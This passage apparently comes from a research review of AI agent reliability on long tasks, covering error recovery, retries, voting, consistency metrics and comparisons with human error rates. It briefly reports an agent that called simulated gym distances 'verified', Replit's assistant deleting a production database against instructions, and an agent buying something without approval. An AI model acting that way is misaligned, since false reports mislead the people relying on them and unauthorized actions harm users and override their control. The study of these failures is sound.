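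Rahman and colleagues found less recovery. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of the runs that had one. In 38.5 percent, the agent never noticed the mistake. The two studies used different definitions. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it took the agent off every path that could still solve the task, which excludes many small slips. They counted a recovery only if the agent solved the whole task, so repairing the first mistake did not qualify if a later one made the agent fail.

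Their figures do not cover every failure, either. In about 43 percent of the failed runs, the agent went wrong gradually, with no single decisive mistake to find and undo.

### Evidence that agents do not use

Agents often overlook errors even when they have evidence of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. The error that led to failure occurred a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, something the agents saw or wrote contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction.

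Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

When agents responded to a problem, they usually made a new plan or tried again. They did so in 34 runs and never fully removed the error. Typically they changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned. Restoring the agents to the moment before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have failed the same way again.

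The AI model Claude annotated these runs, and the paper reports no test of whether human annotators would agree with one another. In 59 percent of the cases that could be compared, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the decisive mistake that people had previously marked. The two labels were defined slightly differently, so some disagreement is expected.

The sample also can't be used to calculate a recovery rate, because it leaves out every run in which the agents repaired their errors and succeeded. In 11 of the failed runs, Claude placed the fatal error later than people had, and in most of these the agents had repaired the earlier mistake and then failed because of a different one.

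Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, tested agents on errors that had led to failure. They took failed runs by six agents, stopped them at various points up to 25 steps after the decisive mistake, and had each agent resume its own run without warning it that anything was wrong. No agent noticed the error in more than 44 percent of cases at any stopping point. Given three tries, no agent completed more than 25.5 percent of the tasks. The same agents had already failed to repair these errors once, so the errors were probably harder than average.

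Noticing the error made little difference. Agents succeeded in 15.6 percent of runs when they noticed it and 12.2 percent when they did not. They often identified a problem but repaired only some or none of the damaged files or records.

The source of an error became harder to find as the agents took more steps. They could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so 25 steps after a mistake, they could no longer see the screenshot that showed it. Between 20 and 25 steps, the share of errors that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed rose from 16.2 to 21.0 percent, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 25.5 to 18.9 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that an error becomes easier to notice as its effects spread, while its cause becomes harder to find. The cases at 20 and 25 steps were not all the same, which may explain some of the change.

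An agent that starts again from the beginning does not have to locate the error, but it loses all the good work as well.

### Reflection alone and signals from outside

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when they reviewed their work without any new information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of self-correction from correction with outside signals, such as search results, the output of a program or comments from a person. If a model improves its answer after seeing a failed test, that does not show it could have found the mistake unaided.

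The 2023 result describes models that were not trained to correct themselves. Researchers have since taught this skill through reinforcement learning, using methods such as SCoRe and S²R, as described in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026). *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that both kinds of correction improved results, with steadier gains when models could consult outside sources. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that the effect of reflection depends on the task. The survey by Chen and colleagues still concludes that reflection alone does not reliably improve reasoning. The general claim that models cannot correct themselves is therefore out of date, but having an agent only reread its own work remains a weak safeguard.

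Better models may have more trouble correcting the errors they still make. Li (2026), cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors by reflection than did stronger models, whose errors were deeper.

Reflection can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and this risk matters more as agents improve. Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of steps right and reviews each one, correcting 30 percent of its wrong steps but spoiling 1 percent of its right ones. The review fixes 0.3 percent of all steps and spoils 0.99 percent, so accuracy falls to 98.3 percent. The task length at which the agent has an even chance of success drops from 69 steps to 41. The review would raise accuracy only if it spoiled fewer than about one right step in 330.

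Agents rarely have to rely on reflection alone to notice errors, since almost every action returns some result. The more plainly a result shows the error, the more it helps. In an experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, researchers made tools return faulty results. Agents reported the problem in 91 percent of trials when the tool gave an explicit error, but in only 59 percent when it gave a plausible wrong value.

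Software engineering gives agents unusually good feedback, because test results and error messages arrive within seconds. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76 percent of cases, yet solved the task 72 percent of the time. In computer use, which in this study meant tasks in a command-line terminal, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19 percent of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Programming agents can use tests to discover that their work is wrong and later to confirm that the repair worked. The computer-use tasks may also have been harder, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

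When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven. High success rates in programming are therefore weak evidence of how well the same agents would recover in work where mistakes produce no error message.

### Whether agents are getting better at recovery

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. They sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. An agent using GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 failures, while one using OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. Giving up too early caused half of o1's failures and about a quarter of GPT-4's, though the tasks o1 failed were harder. In most of METR's tasks, a single mistake does not ruin the attempt, so these agents usually had a chance to recover. Their time horizons may be shorter on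 work where they cannot recover from mistakes.

Duan and colleagues saw a similar improvement between two generations of the same model family. In desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46 percent of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66 percent. The gap was about as large on tasks where every tested model had made errors, so easier tasks do not explain the newer model's higher rate. At those rates, the newer model could complete tasks about 1.6 times as long, even if it made errors just as often.

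Developers can also train models to recover from errors. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model that repaired only 19 percent of its wrong steps. Li and Cai looked for points where the model had gone in circles or where one attempt at a task had turned out worse than another. A stronger model wrote a hint about what had gone wrong, and Qwen3-8B continued from that point with the hint in view. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the original attempts and the continuations together, with the hints removed so that it would learn to recover unprompted. Training made the new actions in a continuation more likely if it scored higher than the original attempt, and less likely if it scored lower. In one run after training, the model set a budget limit of 20,000 dollars when the user had meant 20,000 yuan, then noticed the mistake and changed the limit to 2,857.14 dollars.

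The trained model repaired only 2.5 percentage points more of its wrong steps than a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its overall score rose from 39.6 to 45.4 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning had reduced the number of errors but barely changed the share that the model repaired. Making fewer errors can extend a run as much as repairing more of them.

Hu and colleagues got a larger effect by training a model on 8,577 examples of recovery from real failures. The share of inherited errors it noticed rose from 19.9 to 35.2 percent. Training on an equal amount of successful work raised the share only to 23.6 percent, so most of the gain came from the recovery examples. The model trained on recoveries also completed 24.5 percent of tasks when it started from scratch, up from 9.2 percent before training. But when it resumed one of its own tasks 20 or more steps after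 the mistake, it still never completed it.

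## Retries, independent checks and voting

An agent that cannot repair its mistakes within a run may still finish the job if it can try again, or if several runs do the same work and a vote decides the answer. The theory behind this dates from the early years of electronic computers, when the mathematician John von Neumann asked in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956) whether a machine could give reliable results when each of its parts sometimes fails. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that it could, because animal brains reliably carry out long chains of computation with noisy components.

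### Majority votes

Von Neumann's basic tool was the majority vote. Suppose three independent answers to a yes-or-no question are each right 90 percent of the time. All three are right 72.9 percent of the time (0.9³), and exactly two are right 24.3 percent of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. Voting cuts the error rate by a larger factor when the individual answers are more accurate. If each is right 99 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.03 percent of the time. An agent that took such a vote at every step would complete a 100-step task 97 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent without voting.

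The device that counts the votes can also fail. Von Neumann gave every part, including the vote counter, the same chance of error, ε. If each of the three incoming answers is wrong with probability η, the result of the vote is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε is 1 percent and the answers start out wrong 10 percent of the time, one round of voting cuts the error rate to 3.7 percent, a second to 1.4 percent and a third to 1.1 percent. The rate then settles just above 1 percent, because the last vote counter can itself err. If ε is 1/6 or more, further rounds push the error rate toward 50 percent, the same as a coin toss. In a real machine, the parts that do the work between votes also add errors. In von Neumann's first complete design, ε had to be below 0.73 percent.

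That design roughly tripled the number of parts with each layer of computation, so a calculation 160 layers deep would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. Von Neumann therefore proposed sending each signal along a bundle of wires, counting it as a yes if at least 93 percent of the wires were on and a no if at most 7 percent were. With parts that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a faulty result in about 3 percent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about three operations in ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. Adding 25 percent more wires to each bundle would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable.

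Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of the time. However, *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) summarizes later theory showing that the number of copies has to grow only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, provided that the parts' error rate is below a threshold.

Von Neumann's calculations make the simpler assumption that parts fail independently, though he thought it "a good deal more realistic" to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the machine.

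### At least one success, or success every time

Retries work differently from votes, because a single good run is enough if something can pick it out. An agent that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If its runs are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90 percent chance in 22. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.9 percent chance in ten attempts.

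Researchers call the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test ten versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^k is more relevant to a company whose agent handles the same kind of refund request every day, because each failure affects a different customer.

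Real runs on the same task are correlated, because some tasks are much harder for an agent than others. Suppose an agent always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest, which is roughly how GPT-5 performed near its time horizon. Its average success rate is 50 percent, but it succeeds at least once in ten attempts on only 67 percent of tasks (1/3 + 1/3 × 0.999).

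| Runs (k) | pass@k, independent runs | pass@k, tasks in thirds | pass^k, independent runs | pass^k, tasks in thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 | 75 percent | 58 percent | 25 percent | 42 percent |
| 4 | 94 percent | 65 percent | 6 percent | 35 percent |
| 10 | 99.9 percent | 67 percent | 0.1 percent | 33 percent |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few retries. If an agent has failed a task nine times, the task is almost certainly one it can never solve, and a tenth attempt has about a one in 1,000 chance of success. But the same differences between tasks make pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, much higher than it would be if attempts were independent, because the agent solves some tasks every time.

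To allow for such differences, researchers have to calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results, because putting the average success rate into the formula gives the wrong answer. The usual estimate of pass^k, given by Zhao, is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successful ones divided by the number of ways to choose k from all the runs. If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, its estimated pass^2 is 6/15, or 40 percent.

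*Beyond pass@1* cites a result from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61 percent of the shopping tasks in a single run, but its chance of completing a task in all of eight runs was 25 percent. If the runs had been independent, that chance would have been 1.9 percent (0.61⁸).

### How consistent agents are in 2026

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

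They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if only three do. Average consistency was low for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both tests. The researchers had turned off random sampling where a model allowed it, so the remaining randomness in those models came only from small effects such as rounding differences and server load.

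Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because larger models can use more approaches to a task. But a model that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score, so interpreting the score requires the success rate too.

Runs agreed much more often in METR's data, partly because many of METR's tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. Rabanser and colleagues also used only two tests, with one software framework for each, so their scores may not apply to other work.

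### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used voting to get language models through a task far longer than any in METR's set. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, single models had gone wrong within a few hundred moves.

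Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. The prompt contained the previous move, the current position of the disks and a rule for choosing the next move. The model replied with its move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. No prompt included the full record of earlier work, so a long history could not distract the model.

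In a trial on sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini got 0.22 percent wrong. At that error rate, a single series of calls would have a 50 percent chance of a mistake by about move 315, and about a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰³ chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake.

For each move, the software therefore kept asking until one answer was a set number of votes, k, ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

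1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Requiring a larger lead helps only if p is above one half. With a lead of two votes, the chance of getting every move right would be 0.6 percent, but a lead of three would raise it to 98.9 percent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

They also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 10 percent of replies over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 percent of shorter ones. Few replies were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

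The lead in votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, much like the redundancy in von Neumann's machines. The total cost for s steps therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s. At GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, a task of a billion steps would need a lead of four votes for a 95 percent chance of success. The task would be about 950 times as long as the puzzle and cost about 1,270 times as much.

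Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated what each model would cost for a 95 percent chance of success:

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6 percent | 6 votes | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22 percent | 3 votes | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18 percent | 3 votes | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 36 percent | 29 votes | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 percent | 12 votes | $71,200 |

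GPT-4.1 nano cost a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini, but its errors made the whole job 12 times as expensive. The researchers did not use gpt-oss-20B, the cheapest option, because the service that ran it was less dependable.

The experiment shows that a system can complete a million steps without a mistake, using a model that gets about one step in 450 wrong, if it can correct errors at every step. It does not show that agents can do the same in ordinary work, because the researchers supplied a method known to solve the puzzle and the model only had to carry it out. If the method had been wrong, voting would have selected wrong moves. Faulty plans and instructions were common in the failed agent runs discussed earlier.

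The steps also had to be very small, because the software counted votes by looking for identical answers, and longer pieces of work seldom match exactly. By the paper's cost formula, having each call make 1,000 moves instead of one would cost about six times as much, and having it make 10,000 would cost more than two billion times as much. Each position on the pegs contained everything the next call needed, which is rarely true of a half-finished program or investigation.

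Finally, the calculation requires errors to be mostly independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. Each trial had only about 22 errors, so the result rules out heavy overlap but could easily miss a few unusually hard moves. The full run contained some, including one that took 18 votes because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If it had made that mistake more often than it gave the right answer, more votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

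In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let models decide how to break up multiplication problems instead of giving them a method. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step toward less scripted work, although multiplication has exact answers and is easy to divide into parts.

### When retries help an unsupervised agent

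Retries help an unsupervised agent only if it has a trustworthy checker, it can restore the starting state, and its errors differ from one attempt to the next.

Without a checker, the agent cannot know when to try again or which result to keep. A poor checker can make retries harmful. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result but also one wrong result in ten, and the agent stops at the first accepted result. With tasks divided into thirds as before, allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the share of tasks with an accepted correct result from 50 to 64 percent, but it also raises the share with an accepted wrong result from 5 to 25 percent. Most of the wrong results come from tasks the agent can never do, because each retry is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong result. An agent working alone would then build on those results as if they were correct.

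Agents' judgment of their own work is not yet a dependable substitute for independent checks. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rates better than older models' did. However, an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks to retry. Newer models were generally better at reporting higher confidence for successes than for failures in customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest did worse.

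Retries also need a clean start. In *Beyond pass@1*, every run began with a fresh copy of the files, so a failed run could not damage the next one. An agent working on a live system may not have that protection. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's approval. Retries increase the chance of at least one accident by the same formula that increases the chance of at least one success. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of doing permanent damage, ten attempts have a 9.6 percent chance.

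Neither retries nor majority votes fix errors that recur on every attempt. If an agent always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time, its success rate is 50 percent. When its wrong answers agree with one another, a majority vote leaves that rate at exactly 50 percent, however many runs are used, because the agent still fails the tasks it never solves and the vote is still right only half the time on the 50-50 tasks. On a task where each run is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers the success rate to 35 percent with three runs and to about 2 percent with 101.

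Meyerson and colleagues suggest making errors less alike by rewording the prompt or using different models. Rewording may work, since Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents' success changed when the same instructions were reworded. This sensitivity makes a single run less dependable, but it could make a retry with a reworded prompt more likely to succeed than one with the same prompt. A second model helps as a voter or checker only if it gets different tasks wrong from the first.

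Some shared failures originate outside the model. During preparations for *Beyond pass@1*, calls to two models kept failing because their only provider had no capacity for them. Retrying could not help, so the researchers replaced both with models available from at least 14 providers.

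## Human error rates and human self-correction

People finish projects that take years, such as building bridges and writing operating systems, despite making errors along the way. Someone who takes 100 nontrivial actions a day and gets 99.9 percent of them right would make about 23 errors in a working year of 230 days. By the formula p^n, the chance of making none would be about one in ten billion, so people would almost never finish long projects if every error were fatal. An error rate per step therefore cannot show by itself that an agent is incapable of long work. The outcome also depends on how many errors are caught, who catches them and how much harm the rest do.

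### Estimates for nuclear control rooms

Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) lists the chance of error for each kind of action a plant operator takes. Bell and Swain applied its tables in a companion guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An experienced operator following a long written procedure without ticking off the steps has a 1 in 100 chance of skipping any given step. The chance of misreading a value is 1 in 100 for a graph and 1 in 1,000 for a digital display.

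According to the guide, most of these figures are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants rather than measured frequencies, and the ranges around them rest on judgment. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), gives much the same range, with one error in 100 to 1,000 actions as normal and one in 10,000 to 100,000 as exceptionally good.

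Analysts then adjust the figures for stress and for dependence between steps. Moderately high stress doubles the chance of error on simple steps and multiplies it by five on tasks that require monitoring or decisions. If an operator has just failed at one step, the chance of failing at a related one rises from 1 percent to about 5, 15 or 50 percent, depending on how closely the two are linked. The same scale applies to a second person checking the first, so a checker who would miss 1 percent of errors when working independently misses about half when relying heavily on the first operator.

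Bell and Swain worked through an emergency in which a reactor slowly loses cooling water. Nine possible errors could each make the response fail. Multiplying the chances of avoiding them gives these results:

| Conditions | Chance that the response fails |
|---|---|
| One operator, no unusual stress | 5.1 percent |
| One operator under moderately high stress | 15.3 percent |
| Two operators under the same stress | 8.2 percent |
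| Two operators and an alarm for one of the steps | 7.3 percent |
| The same, with two displays made easier to read | 4.2 percent |

The guide gives the last three figures, and the first two follow from its rates for single steps. The second operator catches only about half of the first operator's errors because he is busy on the telephone and mostly trusts his colleague. In this example, an operator recovers from his own error only when something prompts him. The alarm reminds him of a skipped step 95 percent of the time, even when ten alarms sound at once.

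Kelly and Boring also quote estimates that human error accounts for 60 to 87 percent of risk in the airline industry. These figures are shares of risk, not error rates, so they rise whenever equipment becomes more reliable, even if people err no more often.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheet errors are easier to measure, because researchers can set a problem with a known answer and check every cell. In *Hitting the Wall*, Raymond Panko asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet for a bid to construct a wall, a problem designed to need no special knowledge. Only 1.7 percent of the cells were wrong, but 38 percent of the spreadsheets contained an error. The students made about 0.4 errors per spreadsheet, which implies about 24 cells in each. For 24 cells, p^n predicts errors in 34 percent of spreadsheets, close to the 38 percent observed.

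Other experiments gave worse results. *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) combines studies in which about a thousand people built spreadsheets, mostly of 25 to 50 cells. Of these spreadsheets, 51 percent contained errors. People working alone got 5.6 percent of cells wrong, and pairs got 3.8 percent wrong. Experience made no significant difference. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2015) put the average error rate at 3.9 percent of cells, within an expected range of 1 to 5 percent. If 100 formulas all fed into one total, the total would be right 37 percent of the time at a 1 percent error rate and 2 percent of the time at a 3.9 percent error rate.

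In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell warns against applying laboratory error rates uncritically to spreadsheets in use, because people work under different conditions outside the laboratory. But *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) cites four audits that found errors in 91 percent of the 54 working spreadsheets they covered.

All these rates count errors that remained after people had finished, so they exclude any that the builders noticed and fixed along the way. The experiments do not show what share of errors they fixed this way, only how well people find errors when they look for them afterwards. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that people inspecting a spreadsheet alone find 50 to 60 percent of the errors planted in it. In software, lone inspectors find 40 to 60 percent of errors and groups find 70 to 80 percent.

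The cell error rates are not far from the 3 to 5 percent of steps that Rahman and colleagues found agents getting wrong. A cell is not the same unit as an agent's step, so comparing these rates does not establish whether people or agents are more reliable. But people evidently do not manage long projects by making errors hundreds of times less often than agents do.

### Slips and mistaken plans

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself. Someone who means to type 10,000 and types 1,000 has made a slip. Someone who forgets to enter the figure at all has had a lapse. Someone who enters every figure correctly but adds the profit margin to the cost of materials alone, leaving out labor, has made a mistake in Reason's sense, because the plan itself was wrong.

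People often notice slips in carrying out a plan because the result differs from what they expected. A mistake in the plan itself is harder to notice because each step turns out as intended, and checking the work against the plan only confirms that they followed it. An error in a construction estimate, for example, may not show until the finished building costs more than the bid.

*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) gives some support for this. Inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors that people had made naturally while building spreadsheets. They found 69 percent of execution errors but 48 percent of mistakes. The 69 percent figure is based on only 11 detected errors, and the inspectors were checking other people's work, so the study is weak evidence about how well people catch their own errors.

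The same study tested two programs that flag suspicious cells. They caught almost no errors, and fewer than 2 percent even of the execution errors, which are more likely to leave visible traces. They did best on the kinds of error that people were already good at finding, so they would have added little as a second check.

Kelly and Boring describe two hospital accidents that show how a false belief can undermine later checks. In one, in 1991, a physicist programmed a radiation machine from the wrong patient's chart. He and a doctor then checked the machine's printout against the same chart, so the figures matched. The error was discovered only because an observer asked how long the treatment would take, and the doctor said 90 seconds while the physicist said more than 400.

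In the other accident, in 1992, a radioactive source stayed inside a patient after treatment and a radiation alarm went off. Four staff members knew about the alarm, decided it was faulty and reset it, although they had a handheld meter that would have shown whether the alarm was right. The source remained in the patient for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the NRC's medical consultant judged that the radiation had probably contributed to her death.

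Agents show a similar weakness. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, most failures came from faulty plans, instructions or stopping rules, and agents seldom acted on contrary evidence. The fair comparison is with how often people discover that their own plan is wrong, rather than how often they catch typing errors. The evidence above suggests that people seldom discover a faulty plan when they work without anyone to question them.

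### People on METR's tasks

People and AI agents attempted the same tasks in METR's records, so they can be compared directly. In Hamilton's Weibull fits, people had a lower shape parameter than leading models (0.37 against 0.6 to 0.9), meaning their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. In a February 2026 update, Hamilton found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same overall hazard as people but still had a higher shape parameter. Hamilton took this as a sign that people are better at correcting errors, provided that the Weibull curve is the right one to use. Models' shape parameters showed no link with their size, so larger models might not gain this advantage automatically.

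Hamilton also wrote that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes "rarely fail later". The fitted curve does not support a claim that strong. With a shape of 0.37 and a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes, about 74 percent of people would get through the first ten minutes. A third of those people would still fail before 98 minutes, and nearly three quarters of them would fail before 16 hours.

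The human results also need more caution than the models' results. METR's experts worked under a time limit, and many of their failed attempts ended for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Such endings alone can produce a low Weibull shape. Suppose that people have a constant hazard with a half-life of eight hours, but one attempt in five ends early for an unrelated reason, whatever the length of the task. They would complete 73 percent of one-hour tasks and 40 percent of eight-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape of 0.52, even though the hazard is constant. A time limit has the opposite effect because it turns slow successes on long tasks into failures, which makes the curve steeper. The fitted shape does not show which effect is larger.

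METR's curve for people implies that experts fail about 7 percent of one-minute tasks. Professionals who were trying hard would probably do better than that at looking up a fact, so many of the failures may have had little to do with difficulty.

Whether Claude Opus 4.5's reliability appears to decline in the way that people's does depends on which of two reasonable curves is fitted to the same data. Ord had expected the model to have a more human shape, because its 50 percent horizon was excellent and its 80 percent horizon only average. Hamilton's fit instead gave it the usual shape for a model, which left Ord "pretty puzzled". On METR's log-logistic curve, however, the model's slope is almost identical to people's.

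### Horizons measured relative to people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes replacing the fixed 50 percent success rate with whatever rate people achieve at each task length. An agent's horizon would then be the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's experts. Requiring 50 percent of an agent before calling it "human-level" makes little sense if people succeed much less often on long tasks. METR's curve for people gives a 22 percent success rate on 16-hour tasks. The post extends the curve to one-month tasks and gets 3 percent, but it appears to count a month as 730 hours. For a working month of 167 hours, the curve gives about 7 percent.

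The calculation finds where the two log-logistic curves cross. If people have a 50 percent horizon h_p and slope β_p, and the agent has h_a and β_a, they are equally reliable on tasks of length

t = (h_a^β_a / h_p^β_p)^(1/(β_a − β_p))

On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.84, compared with 98 minutes and 0.56 for METR's human experts. Their success curves cross at about four and a half hours, so GPT-5 was more reliable than the experts on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. Across successive models, this crossing point, the human-relative horizon, doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months.

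For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, because the two slopes are so close that the exponent becomes very large. The model's odds of success on a one-minute task are about twice people's, and that advantage shrinks by only about 2 percent each time the task doubles in length, so it takes nearly 39 doublings to disappear. If the advantage shrank by 4 percent per doubling, the horizon would be about 15 months.

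The post warns against reading much into the figure, since small errors in the slopes change it hugely and both success rates are close to zero at such lengths. METR has played down its human success rates because its experts had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so the post also estimates the horizons for better-motivated people. If they completed half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall from 840,000 years to 36 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's would fall from more than seven hours to 39 minutes.

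The measure depends mostly on people's success rates at long tasks, which are the least reliable part of METR's data. The author's projected date for when AI would overtake people at every task length is less sensitive to those rates, because AI progress is fast. It ranges from September 2026, using METR's measured success rates, to April 2027, assuming that people can complete 80 percent of 16-hour tasks.

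The proposal is right that "human-level" should refer to what people can do, but that standard is less useful for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. Someone relying on the agent's work needs to know how often it succeeds, however badly people would have done. For example, an agent that completed 25 percent of 16-hour tasks would beat METR's experts but still fail three-quarters of the time.

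### What institutions add

Human reliability arguably depends largely on institutions. An employee has colleagues who ask questions, a manager who notices that a project is late, and auditors who check the accounts. Kelly and Boring summarize a similar view from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who sees human error as a symptom of deeper trouble in people's tools, tasks and working environment. METR's experts had almost none of this institutional support, so their failures may be weak evidence of how well a company completes month-long projects.

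The NRC's worksheets, which Kelly and Boring teach, estimate how working conditions affect the chance of error. They start with a 1 percent chance of misdiagnosing a problem. Having barely enough time raises it to 10 percent, while having some time to spare lowers it to 0.1 percent. Being in poor condition, for example from fatigue, raises it to 5 percent, and having no written procedure raises it to 50 percent. These are rough working values for analysts, but they imply that an employer can do more for reliability by setting a realistic deadline and letting people sleep than by hiring a slightly more careful person.

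Review by colleagues helps less than one might expect. The Society of Actuaries (2008) reports Panko's finding that groups of four detected two thirds more spreadsheet errors than individuals, while pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. If a colleague catches half of someone's errors and an auditor catches half of the rest, an error rate of 1 percent per step falls to 0.25 percent, and the task length with a 50 percent chance of success rises from 69 steps to 277. This gain is useful but far too small for a project with tens of thousands of steps.

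Institutions also cause errors and let them persist. Kelly and Boring list the problems that 40 NRC inspection teams found after incidents at nuclear plants. Management and organizational problems appeared in 83 percent of the reports and individual issues in 38 percent. Their course also reprints an article by the engineer Sharon Beder on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The rubber seals that played a major role in the accident had shown damage after eight of nine flights in 1985. Many people knew about the damage, but because the shuttle had come back safely each time, managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk.

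The strongest explanation for how people finish long projects is probably that most errors do not ruin them. Kelly and Boring note that people err often, but most errors have no consequences, and people correct many of the others before they do harm. Large organizations, for example, keep operating with errors in their spreadsheets. A project that runs six months late and drops two planned features usually still counts as finished, whereas METR scores each run against a threshold fixed in advance. If METR scored human projects this way, many would fail.

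### A fair comparison for an agent working alone

The fair comparison for an agent working alone is a competent person working alone. Both should have the same instructions, tools and automatic tests, because an unsupervised agent may also use tests and alarms, but neither should have a colleague to catch errors. The person should be rested, have enough time and be paid for succeeding. METR's contractors come close, apart from their time limit and weak incentives, so their success rates are best treated as a minimum for what such a person could achieve.

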